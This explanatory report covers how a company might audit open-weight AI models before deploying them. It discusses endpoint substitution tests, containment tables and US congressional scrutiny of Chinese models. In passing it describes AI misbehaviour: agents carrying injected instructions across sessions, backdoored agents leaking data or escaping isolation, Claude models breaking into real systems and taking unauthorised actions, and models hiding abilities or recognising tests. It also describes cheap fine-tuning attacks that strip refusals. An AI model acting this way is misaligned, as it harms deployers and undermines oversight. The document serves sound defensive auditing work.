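Tools can give a model information that its weights lack. In their work on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues describe a model whose training data had very little information about biological threats, but which could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a relevant textbook or scientific paper. If the company tests the coding agent without web access, it learns little about what the agent can do with a search tool.

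If an agent saves notes for later sessions, a prompt injection in one session can affect what it does in another. The agent could copy a hidden instruction into its notes on Monday and follow it on Friday. Tests that start every task with no saved notes can't reveal this.

### Checking what a host is running

If the company rents access to the model instead of running it, a hash of the downloaded file doesn't show what the host has loaded. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy, collects several answers to each, and measures how much the two sets differ:

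D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are answers from the host, k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character, and E is the average. If the host runs the same model as the trusted copy with the same settings, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source, so D is close to zero.

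To decide whether D is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate D, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a D at least as large as the original D. A very small p-value is evidence that the host's answers come from a different distribution.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against changes such as compression and watermarking. It could also detect light fine-tuning. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

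Honest hosts choose their own sampling settings and default system prompts, so a difference in outputs doesn't prove cheating. When researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies allowed for such choices in *API-TAIL* (2026), an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a host that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model.

The researchers' own test uses the claimed model's weights to score how surprising each answer is. It adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, then counts those that are still extreme. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but it never detected the substitution in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

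Whether an audit can detect a switch to lower precision depends on the model and the prompts, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which audited 24 resold services, adds that a difference in behaviour doesn't identify its cause or the model being served. Even if a service passes an audit, it may have a change that ordinary prompts don't trigger, and the host can load a different model the next day.

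Honest mistakes in running a model can matter as much as substituting another one. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI reports widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its Kimi models, and traces many of the odd scores to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot competes with those hosts, but it has published most of its checks, so customers can run them. One measures whether the model calls tools at the right time and in the right format, because such errors accumulate over an agent's task. Customers who run the model themselves can make similar mistakes. For reliable tool use, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends particular versions of Kimi K2's chat template, the format that marks who is speaking.

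### Whether safeguards can resist removal

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight models. The most relevant to an audit is whether a developer can build safeguards that survive later training. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand training on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred training steps. Even if a safeguard lasted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove it.

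Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data can be over ten times as effective against deliberate retraining as adding safeguards later, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. But Casper and colleagues note that this filtering works best for whole fields of knowledge and does not produce durable refusals, which the coding agent would need.

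Another open problem is how to test a model's safety after tampering. Casper and colleagues looked at ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found that only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report of such tests. The company using the model will usually have to run these tests itself.

Researchers have made progress in understanding and reducing accidental damage to safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that preserved refusals much better than the usual method when models were trained on maths problems. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns a model's recognition of harm into a refusal, which would explain why refusals are often recoverable. These advances help a company keep the safeguards but don't stop someone from deliberately removing them. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000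 Benign Samples* (2026) reports an attack that cut safety scores by more than 60% on average without using any harmful text.

### Which tests to repeat

A sensible rule is to repeat every test whose result could depend on what has changed. If the weights change, every finding about behaviour is in doubt. If only the prompt, tools or host change, findings about the weights file still hold, but those about the system need to be tested again.

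| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or merging | All behavioural tests, the search for hidden behaviour and the backdoor scan |
| Compression | A comparison with the uncompressed model on the same prompts, then prompt-injection tests, real tasks and the backdoor scan |
| System prompt | Harmful and harmless requests, and prompt injection |
| Tool, memory or permission | Whole tasks that use it, including attacks through it |
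| Host | The endpoint test and tool-use checks, before use and at regular intervals |

For the coding agent, the company should finish fine-tuning and compression before it runs the expensive tests, so it only has to run them once. It can then record a hash of the final file and test that model and the original on the same few hundred requests, using the same grader. In Kaya's test of 400 prompts, Llama's compliance fell by an estimated 6 to 14 points, so a test of that size can reveal large changes but may miss small ones. The company should collect several answers to each request, because *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts gave highly unstable results when only the random seed or temperature changed.

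The next steps are to test the agent for prompt injection with its real tools and permissions, and to measure its hacking ability again. Clean results from the original model don't count towards the rule of three for the new version.

Most of the audit's findings still apply to the summariser if the company keeps using the original weights at the same precision and with the same instructions. If the company compresses the weights to fit the offline machine, it should have both versions summarise the same documents and check for new errors. The earlier limit of one serious error in 1,000 summaries would apply to the compressed version only after it had produced another 3,000 summaries without a serious error.

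## Deciding whether and how to rely on third-party weights

Once the company has tested the versions it plans to use, the auditor has to write a conclusion that managers can act on. The audit cannot support a conclusion that the model is safe, although managers will want one.

### Writing the conclusion

A useful conclusion states the claim, the inputs and access it rests on, the measured detection rate of the methods, and what the auditor did not examine. For the summariser, it might read:

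> We checked 3,000 randomly chosen summaries of documents from last year's archive against the originals and found no serious errors. Our reviewers caught 46 of 50 errors that we had inserted into other summaries. Allowing for the errors they miss, we are 95% confident that the model makes serious errors on fewer than about 0.11% of such documents. This result applies to the file with the attached hash, run with the attached settings. We did not test Chinese documents, poor scans or documents written to manipulate the model.

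Inserting known errors measures how well reviewers perform, much as auditing games do for auditors. Without that step, the auditor would have reported a limit of 0.1%, which assumes that reviewers miss nothing. In November 2026, Anthropic similarly advised developers to report statistical uncertainty and record the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

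| An auditor can sign | No auditor can sign |
|---|---|
| "This file matches the one the developer signed." | "Nobody has ever tampered with this model." |
| "The scanner found no trigger. In its published test it found 41 of 47 backdoors, whose makers were not trying to evade it." | "The model has no backdoor." |
| "After we fine-tuned it on solved exercises, the agent completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks." | "The agent can't do the other 28." |
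| "When the prompt included our name, 22% of its programs had a security flaw, against 21% without it." | "The developer means us no harm." |
| "On 3 December we tried to reach the internet from the agent's machine by every route on this list, and failed." | "The agent will never try to send our code to anyone." |

Although an auditor can't show that a model will never attempt a particular action, the last row suggests testing whether the machine would block the attempt.

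METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews that are useful templates. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately, so readers could tell which evidence they could check. An auditor should also be free to report that a case is unproven. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, which is different from concluding that the risk was high.

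### How far an audit reaches with the developer's help

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (August 2026), argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that Anthropic did not intend. It divides the argument into eight claims and grades most of them. For example, it rates severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive as "very unlikely". Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, knowledge of how it trained these models, and tests of the finished models. A company that downloads weights has only the tests. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may hide abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes.

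In October, METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

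The company can't rely on this conclusion, even for Anthropic's models, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be able to leave a security hole in payment software. An argument from limited capability also has to be remade for each stronger model.

The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. A second METR team had much more access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. In their accompanying assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agree that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but find it plausible that the models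 had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The extra access helped outside readers less. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence about the pace of development, saying it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, so readers at least know that evidence was withheld.

Access also doesn't help auditors when nobody has invented the method they need. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies rarely make standard claims that outsiders could verify or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

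The company downloading the model knows less about it than METR knew about Claude. It therefore has to plan for the possibility that its audit missed a flaw, and it needs a different plan for each job it gives the model.

### The offline summariser

If the summariser has a backdoor, it still can't send documents anywhere without a network connection, so it can do harm mainly through the summaries staff read. It could leave out a penalty clause whenever a certain supplier's name appears. It could also add a web link with confidential text hidden in the address, and that text would leak if someone opened the summary on a connected computer and clicked the link.

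The company first has to make sure that the machine is offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Trying to reach the internet from the summariser's machine, and again after any maintenance, gives better evidence than a network diagram or a later search of the logs.

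A small program can then strip links and hidden characters from each summary, leaving plain text. Restarting the model for each document stops one document from affecting the next.

Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. If the model has to give a page number for every statement, staff can quickly catch inventions, but page numbers don't help them find a clause the summary omits. The company could have a second model list every amount, date and obligation in the document, and flag those missing from the summary. The second model should come from an unrelated family, since models with a common ancestor may share the flaw.

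Random checks by staff are good at measuring ordinary errors and poor at catching a few deliberate ones. At 200 summaries a day, the model produces about 50,000 in a working year. If a backdoor corrupts five of them and staff check 2% at random, the chance that they check even one of the five is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Staff should therefore read the original whenever an important decision depends on it, however good the summaries have been.

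With these limits, the company can reasonably approve the summariser for routine reading. The remaining risk is that the summariser slants or shortens a document that nobody thought important and the second model misses it. Because the company keeps the originals, it can usually correct such a mistake once someone notices it.

### The coding agent

The coding agent could do much worse with the same backdoor. It could send code or passwords to a stranger, delete data, or plant a security hole in software that customers use. A single command may be enough to cause this damage, and a prompt injection could cause it in a model with no backdoor. The methods that provably remove backdoors without finding them don't apply to tasks like writing code, so the company has to limit what the agent can access.

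| Limit | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A disposable machine for each task | Damage that spreads or outlasts the task | The agent finds a flaw in the isolation software |
| A filter that allows connections only to listed addresses | Sending code to a stranger | The agent hides data in requests to a permitted site |
| A separate program that holds the passwords and makes permitted calls | Theft of passwords | The agent misuses the calls it may make |
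| A person who must accept each change to the code | Unreviewed code reaching customers | The reviewer misses a subtle flaw |
| Logs on a system the agent can't alter | Hidden tracks | Nobody reads the logs in time |

Anthropic relies on a similar mix for its own models, according to its August risk report, including isolated environments, code review, classifiers that block actions, and monitors that read transcripts afterwards. A monitor that raises an alarm an hour later can help the company undo a bad code change but not a password leak, so anything irreversible needs a block or a human decision beforehand.

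Decoys are easy to add. For example, the agent's files can include a false password that no legitimate task needs. If the agent tries to use it, the company has a strong reason to stop the agent and investigate, whether the cause is a backdoor, an injected instruction or a model that goes beyond its task.

Code review is a weaker protection than it may appear. Suppose a backdoored coding agent plants ten security holes in a year, and reviewers have an independent 80% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if the company stopped the agent at the first hole it caught, an average of only (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.25 holes would get through before then.

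But reviewers would have to recognise the first hole as a reason to stop. A planted hole may look like one of the ordinary mistakes that are common in model-written code, so most reviewers would fix it and carry on. Recording every flaw by project and library gives the company a better chance of noticing a pattern, such as a cluster around one payment library.

The company shouldn't give this agent standing credentials for live systems. It can start the agent on internal tools where a flaw would do little harm, with all the limits in the table, and let it propose changes but not deploy them. A good record there would justify more work of the same kind, but would be little evidence against a backdoor that responds only to payment code. For payment code, the company should either keep the agent out or have a security specialist review every line.

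Even then, the specialist may miss a subtle flaw, and an agent with stronger hacking skills than the company measured may escape its isolated machine. If the company finds either risk unacceptable, more testing of the model won't help, and the company should not use the agent.

### What three companies told Congress

DoorDash, the food delivery company, plans to divide its work in roughly this way. Fortune (2026) reports that the company intends to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models, which are much cheaper.

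DoorDash was one of three companies in the congressional investigation that began with letters to Anysphere and the rental platform Airbnb in April 2026. According to Uren's Lawfare article *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), all three told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the "limited flexibility" of closed ones.

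Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives figures from the committees' report for Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the machines of US-based service providers. Each day, one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. An error rate of 0.11% in those summaries would mean 275 serious errors a day, so a limit that suits the invented company might not suit Airbnb.

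DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models into more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs. It estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost at once. It told the committees that it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted". It also checks files against hashes, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards. Most of these precautions would still help if a model had a backdoor that DoorDash had missed.

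Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere could make that business judgement without finding anything wrong with Kimi's weights.

### The House report

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published their joint report on 20 November. It makes 12 recommendations, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Several would restrict Chinese models, barring them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees also recommended banning the models from federal systems and prohibiting the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.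 The ban on federal use would allow narrow waivers, according to Bot Mutiny.

Two other recommendations would help anyone who downloads models, regardless of their views on China: a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the AI components in a product. The committees warn that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. With a bill of materials, Cursor's customers could have learned about Kimi from Anysphere itself. If someone later found a backdoor in a base model, companies could quickly check which of their products contained that model. The list would not show whether any component was safe, and it would depend on suppliers filling it in honestly.

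Companies may need such an inventory anyway. According to ComplexDiscovery, the committees asked DoorDash to identify every Chinese model it had evaluated or used since January 2025 and to provide its security tests and risk assessments. A company without records would have struggled to answer.

Uren supports the committees' proposal to build an American alternative but finds their account of specific risks "a bit handwavy". The committees say that the risks are growing and that ordinary evaluations may not detect them. Uren replies that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect, and that companies should plan for this regardless of where a model was made.

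This criticism is largely fair when applied to the company's decision. The committees do cite research on less secure code after political prompts, but that evidence is mixed and doesn't show intent. They also cite a test in which modifying the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) for about $4,400 cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is a serious danger to anyone criminals might attack with the modified model, but it doesn't make the original more dangerous to a company that uses it to summarise contracts.

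### Using a closed model instead

The company could avoid third-party weights by paying for a closed model through an API, an interface for sending requests to the supplier's machines. It would lose much of the audit described so far, because it couldn't scan the weights, read activations or record a hash, and the supplier could change the model from one day to the next. The company would also have to send its documents to the supplier.

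In return, the company could hold the supplier responsible. A contract can require the supplier to announce changes, report incidents and pay for certain losses. Common open licences, such as MIT and Apache, provide the files without warranty.

The risk of legal action may put some pressure on suppliers within a court's reach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. These protections are for the public and don't give an ordinary customer the right to inspect a model.

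Outside evaluators have also examined some closed models with the developer's help, which few downloaders can arrange. But a responsible supplier's model can still behave badly. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took unauthorised actions in an AISI test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard practice for hacking tests. Anthropic notes that AISI has since ended that practice. The change limits what a model can reach, and it would have been sensible with an open-weight model too.

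Closed models can also become unavailable, while downloaded weights keep working. Fortune reports that US senators warned that customers will hedge with foreign models if the government can restrict American ones with little notice.

The case for the open-weight model is stronger for the summariser, because the documents never leave an offline machine and the summariser's worst failures are fairly easy to contain. The choice is closer for the coding agent. A contract gives the supplier a reason to prevent harm, but compensation won't undo a leak, and both kinds of model need the limits in the table. Renting an open-weight model from a host is a compromise, as Airbnb's arrangement shows. The host can promise to run the right file on secure machines, but it usually knows no more than its customers about how the developer trained the model.

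### Excluding developers by origin

Some organisations refuse models from certain countries whatever the audit finds. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) made the legal argument for this, writing that Chinese law compels developers to give "technical support and assistance" to public security authorities on request.

Trust in the developer also matters for a statistical reason. Suppose the company believes that one developer is ten times as likely as another to plant a backdoor. If both models pass the same scan, and the scan is equally good at detecting either developer's backdoors, both probabilities fall by about the same factor, so the first developer's model is still about ten times as likely to have one.

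The committees also worry about dependence, and compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. Sharma (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, arguing that Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the products around them and profit from the dependence. The committees add that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

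The first argument for judging a model by its use is that a downloaded file doesn't change. A government that puts pressure on a developer next year can influence the next version, but not the copy whose hash the company has already recorded. Excluding a country's models also doesn't protect against careless developers elsewhere or outsiders who poison public data. Chinese developers differ widely in government tests, so nationality is a poor substitute for testing. A model's nationality can also be hard to establish, as Composer 2 showed.

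Exclusion also costs money, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, according to Uren. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told lawmakers that open and closed models alike need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Huang has an interest in the wide use of open models, which run on NVIDIA's chips. Safeguards also work only if companies pay for them, and Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will "as always" ignore security in pursuit of a lower initial cost.

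A model's origin should matter most where a single hidden failure would greatly benefit a hostile government and be hard to contain. Military systems and power grids meet both conditions, so the committees' proposed limits there are easier to defend than a general ban would be. For the offline summariser, origin should matter little unless the documents cover subjects on which the developer's government requires a particular position. For the coding agent, origin is a fair way to choose between two models that did equally well in tests, but the agent needs the same containment whichever model the company picks.

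Governments may make this decision for some companies. An order made public in October 2026 already bans DeepSeek from US federal civilian systems, and a company bidding for federal contracts could find other Chinese models excluded too. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the administration has considered a milder rule for other companies, which would make them disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.
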